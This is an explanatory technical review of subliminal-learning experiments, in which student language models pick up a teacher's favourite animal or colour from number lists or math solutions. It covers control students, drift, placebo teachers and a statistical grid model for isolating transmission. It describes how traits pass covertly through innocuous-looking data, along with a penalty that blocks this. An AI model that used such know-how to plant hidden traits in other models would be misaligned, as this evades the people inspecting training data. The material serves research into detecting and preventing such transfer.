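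In the most extreme case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for vermilion was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to answer "vermilion", but about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and 54,000 times as likely to answer "red". Scarlet had 83% of the probability that the student gave to the 30 colors, whereas in the base model blue had 88%. A search for "vermilion" would have found almost no change in a student whose favorite color had gone from blue to scarlet. However, these figures cover only exact lowercase answers, and the base model gave lowercase "blue" a probability of just 0.02%, so the shares may not match what the student would usually write.

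Subtracting a control student's results doesn't isolate an effect on the target either. Amjith and colleagues ranked 30 possible answers by their gain over the base model, and the trait came first for 5 of 30 students. "Hawk" ranked above "eagle" for eagle students, and "scarlet" above "crimson" for crimson students. When they measured gains over a control student instead, the trait came first for only one student. Its average rank was still 3.8, far better than the 15.5 expected by chance, so the teacher's prompt clearly had an effect, but not only on the target word.

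### Mentions in everyday answers

Feng and colleagues recommend asking questions unrelated to animals and counting how often the student mentions its animal. This catches students that the one-word question misses because they answer "Qwen". One test uses the prompt "Tell me a short story.", and another uses ten everyday prompts on topics such as budgeting and forming habits. To compare four animals across LoRA ranks, they used two prompts, "Describe your perfect weekend." and "Explain how a computer works.", with 20 answers to each.

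Forty answers are enough to detect a student that constantly mentions cats, but too few to detect a small effect. Each mention changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a student that mentions cats in 5% of its answers would have about a 13% chance of never mentioning them in 40.

The advantage is a low starting rate. In a separate experiment with a smaller model and a different kind of training data, Feng and colleagues found that the untrained model put owls or something owl-like in only 0.5% of its stories. Explanations of how a computer works presumably mention them even less often. A large rise is therefore unlikely to be ordinary variation, but a control student is still needed to rule out that training on any numbers makes the student mention animals more often.

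With 250,000 to 500,000 training examples, cat, owl and dog students at every LoRA rank named their animals more often in response to the one-word question, in stories and in everyday answers. After the team tuned the learning rate, rank-1 rabbit, frog and kangaroo students also mentioned their animals more often in everyday answers. The original study had found no transfer for kangaroos in Qwen2.5-7B.

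Mentions of an animal are good evidence that it is salient to the student but poor evidence of a preference for it, because a student with a bias against owls might also put one in its story as the villain. To measure preference, someone would have to score how the story portrays the owl.

### What the one-word question can support

If a student and a control student answer the favorite-animal question differently, that is evidence that the teacher's prompt changed how often the student names the animal. Calling this a preference also requires a comparison with students of a teacher that has the opposite attitude to the same animal. If both sets of students name the animal about equally often, as with cats, the naming rate is not evidence that the student likes it.

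Even a large gap needs some care. As a simplification, suppose having the trait in mind adds *m* points to the control student's naming rate *c*, a teacher's love adds another *l*, and a teacher's hatred takes away *h*. The expected rates are then:

- loving teacher: *c* + *m* + *l*
- think-about teacher: *c* + *m*
- hating teacher: *c* + *m* − *h*

The naming rates of the loving and hating teachers' students differ by *l* + *h*. For crimson the difference is 62 points, which shows that the teacher's attitude affected the answers. But all 62 points could in principle come from the hatred, and the loving teacher's students might have named crimson so often only because they had it in mind. The naming rate of the think-about teacher's students would settle this, because subtracting it from the rate for the loving teacher's students gives *l*.

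## How far students drift when the teacher has no trait

All three of those calculations start from *c*, the control student's naming rate. If *c* always equaled the base model's rate, the raw shift would equal the transmission effect, and control students would be unnecessary. When an unmodified teacher writes the numbers, we have a mathematical reason to expect the two rates to be close. Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments show that this expectation can hold well but also fails easily.

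### Why a model's own numbers should barely change it

A control student starts as an exact copy of the model that wrote its training data. Fine-tuning makes the recorded replies more probable, but one reply can become more probable only if others become less probable, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose a model continues a list with 7 in 70% of cases and with 3 in the rest, and a single weight, the log-odds of 7, sets these probabilities. A training example with a 7 pushes the weight up by 0.3, and an example with a 3 pushes it down by 0.7, because the model gives 3 a lower probability. In data sampled from this model, 70% of the examples contain a 7, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

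The same is true of any model. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives reply y to request x. Each example pushes the weights along the gradient ∇ log p(y | x), the direction in which the log-probability of that reply rises fastest. Averaged over the model's own replies, the push is

Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible replies. The first step holds because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The last holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

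Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove this for a student identical to its teacher and calculate the remaining noise. The push from a batch of m replies has covariance F/m, where F (the Fisher information) measures how much the gradient varies between replies. So every batch still moves the student a little, in a random direction.

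These random moves add up slowly. A student in Yanagisawa and colleagues' number experiments trains on about 341 batches. If each batch moved the student in an independent random direction, it would end up about as far from its starting point as 18 moves in the same direction would take it (18 is roughly the square root of 341). Fresh replies from the teacher would also tend to pull the student back toward the base model, because no other weights give the base model's replies a higher average log-probability.

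The student is pulled back only because the teacher stays fixed. Huang and colleagues also analyze a student that trains on new data sampled from itself at every step. That student is not pulled back, and under certain conditions its answers become less varied on average, even though each push still averages zero.

### What breaks the argument

The calculation requires replies drawn from exactly the distribution that the student starts with. Real experiments depart from this in several ways.

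One is the filter. Let ρ be the probability that a reply passes it. Averaging the push over only the replies that pass gives

(1/ρ) Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇ρ / ρ = ∇ log ρ

where the sum now covers only those replies. This is no longer zero. It is the direction that makes passing the filter more likely, and Huang and colleagues prove a matching result for training on answers that someone has checked for correctness. For number lists the push should be weak. In Egan and colleagues' control dataset, 26,991 of 30,000 replies passed the filter, or 90%. By learning to pass every time, a student could raise the log-probability of an accepted reply by an average of only ln(1/0.90), or about 0.11.

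The average push also isn't zero if the teacher writes under a system prompt that the student's training examples leave out, because the replies then come from a different distribution. The owl prompt creates a push this way, and that push is the signal the experiment studies. But a neutral prompt about being a helpful assistant would also create some push. Yanagisawa and colleagues avoid this by generating control data with the model's default system prompt, or with none if the model has no default. Discarding unlikely tokens while the teacher writes would also create a push, because the lists would be more predictable than the student's own.

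A third departure is reusing the data. In any set of 7,500 replies, some numbers come up by chance slightly more often than the model's probabilities imply, and three passes through the same replies push the student towards those numbers three times. Tang and colleagues trained some students for 20 passes and found that control students also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

Control students drift most clearly when the teacher is a different model. Tang and colleagues worked with Pythia-160M, a small open model that exists in several versions. Control students trained on their own version's numbers gave "dog" a probability of 1.1%, close to the 0.97% that the untuned model gave it on a similar set of prompts. The team then took students from another version, with different initial weights and a different pretraining data order, and trained them on Pythia-160M's trait-free numbers.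 Their probability for "dog" fell from 0.82% to a median of 0.43% across 56 training settings. The drift also depended on how many example numbers each request showed, which has nothing to do with animals. With 3 to 5 examples instead of 10 to 20, the probability fell only to 0.64%.

### Twelve animals in five models

Yanagisawa and colleagues measured baseline drift in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained each student on 7,500 number lists for three passes, with rank-8 LoRA and three seeds per setting. They then measured the probability that an answer to the favorite-animal question would start with each of twelve animals, which gives 60 combinations of model and animal.

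The control students hardly changed. The largest changes were for the raven in Gemma, from 18.18% to 18.85%, and the dragon in Qwen2.5-7B, from 15.87% to 16.53%. The next largest were a drop of 0.58 percentage points for the owl in Gemma and a rise of 0.57 for the dog in Qwen2.5-3B. The average absolute change over all 60 combinations was about 0.14 points.

This is a better summary than the signed average, which Yanagisawa and colleagues give as +0.03 points, because signed gains and losses cancel out.

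It is unclear whether these figures are final values. Yanagisawa and colleagues write in their main text that they report averages over the checkpoints of a training run, because final values can miss temporary changes, but their appendix describes the same kind of figures as probabilities at the end of training. The changes and probabilities they list agree apart from rounding, so both must come from the same measurement, and one of the descriptions must be wrong or loosely worded. If the figures are averages, a probability that moved steadily would end up about twice as far from its starting value as its average, and the largest drift could be 1.3 points rather than 0.7. Subtracting a control student's figure from a trait student's makes sense in either case, as long as both figures are of the same kind.

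### Larger drift on math reasoning

The same team also trained students on solutions to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. An unmodified teacher wrote the solutions, and the team removed those with a wrong final answer. Control students trained on the remaining solutions drifted much more than those trained on numbers. Qwen2.5-3B students named the dog 11.01% of the time, down 8.85 percentage points from 19.86%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell by 3.16 points. Across five models and eight animals, the average absolute change was about 0.67 points, nearly five times the figure for numbers.

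This filter removes far more than the one for number lists. Qwen2.5-3B solves 43.2% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. If about that share of its training solutions passed, a student could raise the log-probability of an accepted solution by an average of ln(1/0.432), or 0.84, about eight times as much as for numbers. The control students trained only on their own model's solutions, yet their accuracy rose by 12 to 35 points depending on the model, so they clearly learned from the filter. Some of that gain probably came from learning to put the answer in the requested format.

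But the filter can't be the whole explanation. Llama's accuracy rose the most, by 35.2 points, and none of its eight animals moved by more than 0.3 points. Llama's trait datasets contained only 77 to 269 solutions after filtering, and if its control dataset was similarly small, its students had few chances to drift. The team also used batches of 16 instead of the 66 used in the number experiments, which makes the covariance of the noise about four times as large, and LoRA of rank 64 instead of 8. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time.

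With drift of this size, the choice of baseline changes conclusions. The table shows some of Yanagisawa and colleagues' results for reasoning, with rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Model and animal | Base model | Control student | Trait student | Raw shift | Transmission effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, dog | 19.86 | 11.01 | 2.13 | −17.73 | −8.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, dog | 15.97 | 12.81 | 13.09 | −2.88 | +0.28 |
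| Qwen2.5-3B, cat | 8.70 | 6.61 | 10.53 | +1.83 | +3.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dragon | 8.80 | 10.56 | 9.83 | +1.03 | −0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, wolf | 3.06 | 2.66 | 56.64 | +53.58 | +53.98 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, preference for dogs fell half as far in control students as in students of a dog-loving teacher. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell equally far in both groups, so the raw drop isn't evidence that the dog-loving teacher made its students like dogs less. For cats, drift hid half of the teacher's effect. The small gain for dragons disappears after subtracting drift, but with margins of 1 to 2.5 points for both kinds of student, the teacher's effect could be positive or negative. Gemma's preference for wolves rose so much that the baseline doesn't matter.

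### Why common animals move more

Yanagisawa and colleagues found that an animal's probability fluctuated more during a control student's training if it started higher. They measured the fluctuation as the standard deviation of the animal's probability over the course of training. Its correlation with the starting probability was 0.87 for number lists and 0.83 for reasoning, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

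The slopes were 0.014 for numbers and 0.074 for reasoning. An animal that starts at 20% should therefore have a standard deviation about 0.28 points higher on numbers, and 1.48 points higher on reasoning, than an animal that starts near zero. A probability that moves steadily by D points during training has a standard deviation of about 0.29 D, so these differences would correspond to steady moves of about 1 point on numbers and 5 points on reasoning.

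It would be easy to conclude that a model's most common answers are its least stable ones. But the pattern would appear even if fine-tuning disturbed every animal equally. With z as the log-odds of naming an animal, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and its derivative is p(1 − p). A small change δ in the log-odds therefore changes the probability by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, an animal at 20% moves by 1.6 points and an animal at 1% by only 0.1 points.

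No animal in the study had a starting probability p above 26%. Since 1 − p therefore stays between 0.74 and 1, p(1 − p) is nearly proportional to p, and a plot of fluctuation against starting probability would look almost like a straight line. Small disturbances in the log-odds are enough to produce the observed slopes. At a starting probability of 20%, the typical fluctuation in the log-odds would be about 0.02 for numbers and 0.09 for reasoning.

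The results for the Qwen2.5-3B control students trained on reasoning fit this explanation. The probability of naming the dog fell by 8.85 percentage points, while that of naming the panda rose by 0.90, from 0.90% to 1.80%. The odds of naming the dog halved and the odds of naming the panda doubled, so the two changes are equally large on the log-odds scale. The dog has the largest drift in the study mainly because it started with the highest probability.

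The tiny p-values also make the correlations look more certain than they are. The calculation treats the 60 combinations of model and animal as independent, but the results for all twelve animals in each model come from the same few control students.

In a replication, the same margin for drift won't suit every animal. A rise of one percentage point is hard to attribute to drift if the animal starts at 0.1%, but easy if it starts at 20%, especially on reasoning data.

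### Students trained on random numbers

Control students drift little on number lists because they have little to learn from them, and the average training update is close to zero. The small drift therefore doesn't show that training on numbers is harmless. A trait student has more to learn, since its teacher's numbers come from a slightly different distribution. A student trained on the output of a random number generator also has more to learn, because it has to unlearn the base model's tendency to overproduce numbers such as 123.

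Yanagisawa and colleagues also trained random-number students. Their average absolute change was 1.7 points, about twelve times that of the control students. Qwen2.5-3B moved the most, by 3.1 points per animal, and Llama the least, by 0.5.

After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on numbers that no teacher had written, "dog" fell from 19.9% to 4.2% of its answers and "elephant" from 25.5% to 12.1%, while "panda" rose from 0.85% to 4.1%. The twelve animals' combined share fell from about 66% to 43%, and those 23 points went to other animals or to answers that didn't begin with an animal.

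In this model, the rate at which students of a dog-loving teacher named the dog also fell, to 6.4%. The teacher's love of dogs seems to have lowered the rate by 14 points if the baseline is the control student, at 20.4%, but raised it by 2 points if the baseline is the random-number student. Which baseline to use depends on the explanation one wants to rule out. But a fall that also happens with random numbers is poor evidence that anything about dogs passed from teacher to student. More likely, this model names the dog less often after learning almost any unfamiliar stream of numbers.

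The direction of such changes is hard to predict. Training on random numbers lowered the probability of "elephant" in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B but raised it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 4.3% to 7.4%, and in Gemma, from 9.5% to 12.5%. Drift in a random-number student from one model is therefore weak evidence of how a student from another model will drift.

### The subtraction for Qwen2.5-7B

The next table gives Yanagisawa and colleagues' results, in percent, for training on numbers with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that most replications use. Each trait student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for the animal in that row.

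| Animal | Base model | Control student | Trait student | Random-number student | Transmission effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 16.58 | 17.00 | 59.08 | 13.12 | +42.08 |
| Eagle | 3.93 | 3.79 | 33.71 | 6.34 | +29.92 |
| Dragon | 15.87 | 16.53 | 45.98 | 8.97 | +29.45 |
| Cat | 1.70 | 1.67 | 16.62 | 2.68 | +14.95 |
| Owl | 1.66 | 1.75 | 4.99 | 2.57 | +3.24 |
| Penguin | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.96 | 4.84 | +0.32 |
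| Raven | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.93 | +0.20 |
| Wolf | 2.39 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 0.00 |
| Otter | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Ox | 1.61 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 2.56 | −0.83 |
| Elephant | 4.45 | 4.23 | 1.65 | 1.92 | −2.58 |
| Dog | 10.20 | 9.99 | 1.81 | 2.12 | −8.18 |

The panda, eagle, dragon and cat keep large effects whichever column one subtracts. For the panda and the dragon, subtracting the random-number student would even make the effect larger, because random numbers lowered both animals. The owl keeps a smaller effect of 2 to 3 points. (The doubt about a shared first token for "owl" and "ox" applies here too.)

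For the wolf, the trait and control students have the same probability to two decimals, so no measured effect remains after subtracting the control. The margin of 0.62 points on the trait students is wide enough to allow a small effect in either direction.

The penguin shows most clearly why a second comparison is useful. Random numbers raised it by 3.14 points, nearly ten times the 0.32-point gap between its trait students and its control students. Without that comparison, someone might report the gap, with margins of 0.27 and 0.05 points, as weak but real transmission. Random numbers also had a larger effect for the raven. They made the answer about 30 times as likely as in the base model, while a raven-loving teacher's numbers made it about eight times as likely, an increase that looks large on a log-odds scale when seen alone.

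In this model, comparing against the unmodified teacher's control student barely changes the conclusions, since the raw shift and the transmission effect differ by at most 0.7 points for every animal. For number lists, Yanagisawa and colleagues' data give little reason to suspect that earlier studies mistook this kind of drift for large effects. Changes that any new set of numbers would cause are a bigger concern for small effects.

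### When the target animal falls

In 8 of the 60 combinations, trait students named their teacher's favorite animal at least 2 percentage points less often than control students did. All eight involve the cat, the dog or the elephant. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, where control students named the elephant 25.5% of the time and students of an elephant-loving teacher named it 4.0% of the time. In 17 other combinations, trait students named the favorite animal at least 2 points more often than control students did.

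Van der Weijden and colleagues also found that, after training on numbers from a teacher that loved the elephant or the dog, Qwen2.5-7B students named that animal less often than control students did. The same happened with the tiger, which Yanagisawa and colleagues didn't test.

Drift in the random-number students explains some of these cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, trait and random-number students ended within 0.4 points of each other in their preference for both dogs and elephants. In Qwen2.5-3B, random numbers lowered the preference for dogs further than the dog-loving teacher's numbers did. The other five cases need another explanation. For example, the trait student's preference for elephants in Qwen2.5-3B fell 8 points below the random-number student's, and in Gemma the preference for elephants fell in trait students but rose in random-number students.

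Yanagisawa and colleagues point out that the animals that fell often had a high starting probability. A high starting probability leaves room for a large loss but can't cause one by itself, since the panda and the dragon also started at about 16% in Qwen2.5-7B and gained 42 and 29 points. Answers that name no animal could also play a part. In van der Weijden and colleagues' study, about half of the trait students' answers were invalid. The same rate here would cut an animal from 10% to about 5%, but the dog fell to 1.8%. A third possibility is that the probability moved to a related animal, as it moved from vermilion to scarlet. Checking this would require publishing the full list of these students' answers.

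The falls also make average effects misleading. Yanagisawa and colleagues report that the average raw shift grows with the size of the Qwen model, from −0.2 points to +3.4 and +9.1. The near-zero average for the smallest model includes a gain of 6.9 points for the dragon and losses of 8.0 for the cat and 5.9 for the dog. The +3.4 for the middle model includes a gain of 51.2 for the eagle and a loss of 21.5 for the elephant.

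### Probabilities that rise and fall during training

When experimenters stop training can matter as much as the baseline. *Liminal Training*, an earlier paper on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, reports that the trait's probability jumps within the first 10 to 20 adjustments. Yanagisawa and colleagues see sudden rises and reversals in more models, and sometimes the probability returns to where it started. The probability also rises temporarily in some of their control students, so an experimenter who measures only once, early in training, could mistake drift for transmission.

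The gap between a peak and an average can be large. In one experiment, a student trained on math solutions written in French was answering more than 90% of English questions in French within 100 adjustments, but it averaged 74.6% over the whole run.

Tang and colleagues isolated the transmission effect by subtracting a control student's result at every measurement. In eleven versions of Pythia-160M, the effect peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data and was lower after 20. Five versions kept more than 80% of their peak effect, and one kept 11%. In three OLMo models, which have about a billion weights, the effect peaked after 3,750 weight updates and had lost about half its size by the end of training. Ordinary drift can't explain these declines, because the subtraction removes it. The declines also happen over a much longer timescale than the early jumps, so the two may have different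 causes.

Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to prevent transmission by penalizing the student for departing from the base model's next-token probabilities. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first pass and then reduced it steadily to zero. For number lists, this cut the average raw shift from 3.0 points to 0.2. In Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty lowered the rate at which students of a panda-loving teacher named the panda from 59.1% to 15.9%, slightly below the rate for control students.

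With the penalty, the probability of the elephant in Qwen2.5-3B rose from 25.5% to 28.1% instead of falling to 4.0%. Training on the numbers may make a student favour elephants at first, with larger changes to the model later outweighing this effect. If so, the sign of a transmission effect can depend on how far the student has moved from the base model, and a single measurement at the end of training wouldn't show this.

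## What each kind of control student rules out

When trained on number lists, a control student of an unmodified teacher barely changes how often it names each animal, so using its rate as the baseline makes little difference to the result. Suppose a student of an owl-loving teacher still names the owl 5 points more often than that control student. Leaving chance aside, the owl prompt caused the difference, but a prompt about cats might have raised the owl's rate just as much. To find out, experimenters need a control student whose teacher was prompted to love a different animal.

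### Five comparisons

Researchers compare trait students with the base model and with four kinds of control student. The control students' training data comes from an unmodified teacher, a random number generator, a teacher with a different trait, or a placebo teacher. A placebo teacher is fine-tuned on text without the trait, which makes it the natural counterpart of a teacher that got its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

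| Comparison | What it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A high starting rate for the animal | Any effect of the training |
| Student of an unmodified teacher | Effects of the requests, the filter and training on the model's own numbers | Any change in the teacher's numbers, whatever the trait |
| Random-number student | Effects that random numbers have too | Features of model-written numbers unrelated to the trait |
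| Student of a teacher with a different trait | Effects that both traits have | The topic instead of the attitude, or the other trait's own effect on the animal |
| Student of a placebo teacher | Side effects of fine-tuning the teacher | Any text about animals in the teacher's training |

The unmodified teacher matters most when teacher and student are different models. Tang and colleagues trained students from another version of Pythia-160M on numbers from six dog-loving teachers. The median student gave "dog" a probability of about 0.7%, less than the untuned model's 0.82%. But the matched control students, trained with the same settings, had fallen further, so the median difference from the control was slightly positive, at 0.09 points. (Tang and colleagues had picked these six teachers for their strong transfer to this version, so such a small gain is weak evidence.)

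Tang and colleagues train their random-number student on ten integers between 0 and 999, drawn at random for each request, so no model influences the numbers. This student is not simply a stricter version of the control above, because random numbers may change a student more than a trait teacher's numbers do. van der Weijden and colleagues' classifier could hardly distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from trait-free ones, whereas uniformly random numbers lack the model's peaks at 123 and 678 and should be easy to recognize. If preference for the owl rises equally in a random-number student and a trait student, the two rises could therefore have different causes.

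### Would any change to the numbers do the same?

The main objection to relying on an unmodified teacher has four steps:

1. An unmodified teacher's numbers barely change the student.
2. A trait teacher's numbers change it more.
3. A student that changes enough may name different favorite animals, whatever caused the change.
4. The trait student may therefore name the owl more often than the control student only because it changed more.

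Yanagisawa and colleagues' number experiments provide good evidence for the first step. The target animal's probability rose by an average of 0.03 points in control students and 3.0 points in trait students.

Those averages cover only the target animal, so they give limited support for the second step. They would look the same if the owl-loving teacher's numbers made "owl" more likely and changed nothing else. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* provides better evidence. It trained 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from teachers that each preferred a different color. After 43 of the 471 weight updates, "blue" had become less likely in 29 of the 30 students, while most other colors had become more likely.

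The paper measures how similar the 30 students' changes were with an effective rank, which would be 1 if all the changes followed one common pattern and 30 if they followed 30 equally strong patterns. It was 1.09 after 43 updates and 4.74 at the end of training, so the students at first changed in much the same way regardless of their teacher's favorite color. Some of this shared change may come from the filter, which rejected about a fifth of the lists, but a student of an unmodified teacher would probably show much less of it.

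For the third step, the random-number students show that training on numbers can change favorites without any teacher. Applying this to a trait teacher's numbers is an inference, because those numbers differ from the base model's in another way. The fourth step is also an inference, and gives a possible explanation without showing that it is correct for any particular animal.

### Students of teachers with other traits

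A teacher's love of cats or pandas also alters the numbers it writes, so students trained on those numbers should change about as much as the owl-loving teacher's student. If the preference for owls rises only in the owl-loving teacher's student, a general change can't be the reason.

Using a student of a cat-loving teacher as the control assumes that the cat prompt alters a teacher's numbers about as much as the owl prompt does. The prompts differ only in the animal named, but some animals may alter the numbers more than others. One such control student is also too few. If each teacher's numbers randomly raised or lowered how often its student picked the owl, the owl-loving teacher's student would still pick it more often than a single control student half the time.

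In a fuller test, Tang and colleagues trained students of dog-, cat-, lion- and pig-loving teachers in four versions of Pythia-160M and scored each student on ten animals. In all sixteen combinations of trait and version, the teacher's animal gained between 5 and 61 percentage points over matched control students, and no other animal gained more than 1.7 points. For example, training on the lion-loving teacher's numbers, which were also altered, did not make students much more likely to name the dog. For this model, the result is therefore hard to explain as a general change from training on altered numbers.

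The same team also trained students on numbers from a dog-loving and a lion-loving teacher, adjusting all the weights with either plain gradient descent or AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. Gradient descent passed on the preference. AdamW did not, even at a setting that worsened the students' predictions of ordinary text at least as much as gradient descent did. A large change in the student was therefore not enough to produce the preference, even when the numbers came from a teacher that had it.

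The results are less clear in larger models. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, some other animal usually gained more than the teacher's own, and the same was true of cities and colors. Across all three types of trait, another answer gained more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases.

Tang and colleagues' result looks cleaner partly because they measure gains in percentage points, which hide changes in rare answers. But this choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. In the cross-trait paper, ranking answers by final probability instead still put another answer above the teacher's trait in 72 of 90 Qwen2.5-7B students.

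These counts don't refute the reply, because they compare different answers from the same student. If every student drifts towards red, red will beat the teacher's color in most of them. Testing the reply requires comparing the same answer across students, to see whether "emerald" gains more in the student of the emerald-loving teacher than in the other students.

The choice of the other trait matters, because in 508 of the 900 cases a trait from the same group as the teacher's gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, an emerald-loving teacher can raise its student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". Using that student as a control for a green-loving teacher would cancel part of a real effect. A teacher with an unrelated favorite, such as orange, would provide a better control, and several such controls would be better than one.

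The original study of subliminal learning included students of this kind. According to van der Weijden and colleagues, one of its figures shows bars for a condition, "FT: other animals", that the legend omits. They suspect the original team left it out because the values are near zero for all but one or two animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues did not reproduce the condition.

If the reply is right, the values should be near zero, and that would have been worth confirming. The control matters most for the one or two animals whose values are not near zero. It would also have helped explain van der Weijden and colleagues' odd results for the elephant, the dog and the tiger, which students of teachers that loved them named less often than control students did. If students of panda- and wolf-loving teachers also named the elephant less often, the drop would have little to do with the teacher's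 love of elephants.

A control student whose teacher has a different favorite animal can't show whether an effect comes from the teacher's liking for owls or from the mention of owls in its prompt, because only the owl-lover's prompt mentions them. Kim and Choi tested a way around this in their experiments with judge models. They gave one judge the prompt "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and swapped the animals for the other, so that both prompts contained the same words. The trait-related difference between the judges' scores was at most a fifth as large as with the usual prompts, which name one animal each. Most of the difference with the usual prompts therefore seems to come from which animal the prompt mentions, though this could be different for teachers that write numbers.

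### Placebo teachers

Fine-tuning a teacher to prefer an animal also changes its other behavior. Tang and colleagues trained their teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one word and then stop. The teachers also learned to stop early when writing number lists. The untuned Pythia-160M wrote an average of 12.8 numbers per list before reaching the length limit, while a typical teacher trained to prefer dogs wrote about two.

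The control students trained mostly on lists of ten numbers, the most that the filter allows, while many trait students trained on lists of one or two. Experimenters can't measure the effect of this difference with an unmodified teacher, but they could with a placebo teacher trained to give one-word completions to sentences about something other than the trait and then stop.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues handles the length difference differently. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then took lists from the untuned model and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies. The new lists had the same requests and lengths as the control lists and differed only in the numbers. In Pythia-160M, students of dog-loving teachers gave "dog" a probability of 73.0%, students trained on the new lists 45.9%, and control students 1.1%. List length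 can't explain the gap between the students trained on the new lists and the control students.

Next, they shuffled the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits. If 417 had made up 6% of the draws and 532 had made up 0.1%, the two might swap percentages. The shuffled lists were just as uneven and presumably about as unfamiliar to the student, but they favored different numbers. The team did this for dogs and cats in three versions of the model. In five of the six cases, the preference fell to nearly the level of the control students. This is strong evidence that the trait depends on which numbers the teacher favors, and that an equally large change in the frequencies is not enough to produce it.

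Tang and colleagues did use placebo teachers in a second kind of training, in which the student writes the text by continuing short excerpts of ordinary text. The teacher computes its own probabilities for every next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

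An unmodified teacher would be useless here if the teacher and student start from the same model. Its probabilities would match the student's exactly, so the loss would start at its minimum of zero and the control student would stay identical to the base model.

The team made the bear-loving teacher by fine-tuning Pythia-160M on about 8,000 documents, written by another model, that mention in passing that bears are the most beloved animal. For the placebo teacher, the same model wrote documents in the same styles with a neutral detail instead, such as a lighthouse on a team's uniform. The team used a list of about 800 words and two automated judges to remove documents that mentioned animals. From 60,000 documents, they kept about 8,000 and matched them one to one with the bear documents by type of text, voice and length.

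Across several animals and base models, the typical rise in the target's probability over the placebo student peaked at 16 to 43 percentage points, depending on the setup. Both kinds of student got worse at predicting ordinary text by about the same amount, roughly 0.45 nats per token, making the average token about 1.6 times less likely. By this measure, the placebo students also changed a good deal, but they didn't acquire the preference. A student of an unmodified teacher can't provide this comparison.

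The control students are not a perfect match for the trait students. The team excluded any text in which a student mentioned an animal, which removed about 25% of the trait students' text but only 4% of the control students'. The placebo documents also contain no animals, so some of the rise could come from training the teacher on thousands of texts about an animal, regardless of what they said about its popularity.

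Tang and colleagues came closer to an ideal placebo by deleting the sentences about bears from bear documents and training new teachers on what remained. The preference passed to students fell steadily as the share of edited documents rose, and almost disappeared when every document was edited.

Prompted teachers can also have a placebo control. In part of *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, each teacher is prompted to love two named colors, and the control teacher's prompt begins "You love two colors." without naming any. This control rules out effects of the prompt's wording and of colors in general, which a control teacher with no prompt would not rule out.

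### A grid of students and traits

With students of several teachers, each can serve as a control for the others. The experimenters score every student on every teacher's trait and arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each student and a column for each trait. The diagonal cells show how each student scores on its own teacher's trait. A simple statistical model of the grid is

score(i, j) = μ + sᵢ + tⱼ + γ·[i = j] + noise

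Here μ is the overall mean, excluding the extra score on the diagonal. The student effect sᵢ is how far student i is above or below μ across all traits, and the trait effect tⱼ is how far trait j is above or below μ across all students. The bracket equals 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the extra score students get on their own teacher's trait.

In the invented grid below, every student drifts towards the dragon. The scores are increases over the base model in percentage points.

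| Teacher's favorite | Owl | Cat | Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | **4** | 1 | 13 |
| Cat | 2 | **5** | 14 |
| Dragon | 0 | 0 | **15** |

The two students without a dragon-loving teacher still gained 13 and 14 points on the dragon. Looking only at the diagonal would hide this and make love of dragons seem to pass to students far more strongly than love of owls or cats.

In a complete grid, the best estimate of γ is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells:

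γ = (4 + 5 + 15)/3 − (1 + 13 + 2 + 14 + 0 + 0)/6 = 8 − 5 = 3 points

The drift cancels because it affects both means equally. If every student gains *d* points on the dragon for reasons unrelated to its teacher, one of the three diagonal cells rises by *d*, which raises the diagonal mean by *d*/3. Two of the six off-diagonal cells also rise by *d*, which raises the off-diagonal mean by *d*/3. If one student gains equally on all animals, that gain cancels in the same way.

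Differences between cells in the same column are the same whether the scores are raw shifts or transmission effects, because changing the baseline subtracts the same number from every cell in the column. A shared drift adds the same number to every cell, so it cancels too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* uses the same cancellation when it subtracts row and column averages from its grids of log-probabilities.

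The estimate can still mislead in three ways:

- It is an average, and a γ of 3 points could come from one animal with an effect of 9 and two with none.
- The cancellation requires all students to drift equally. If the dragon-lover's numbers simply changed their student more than the other teachers' numbers did, its extra drift towards the dragon would count as transmission.
- Related traits pull γ down, because a tiger-lover's student may really gain on the lion.

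A 2026 experiment applied this model to Pythia-410M, with business, politics and entertainment as the traits. The teachers chose between existing pairs of answers to 10,000 questions instead of writing numbers, and each student learned to prefer the chosen answers. A classifier scored how strongly the students' own text showed each topic. The estimate of γ was 0.149, with a standard error of 0.045 and a 95% interval of 0.061 to 0.238.

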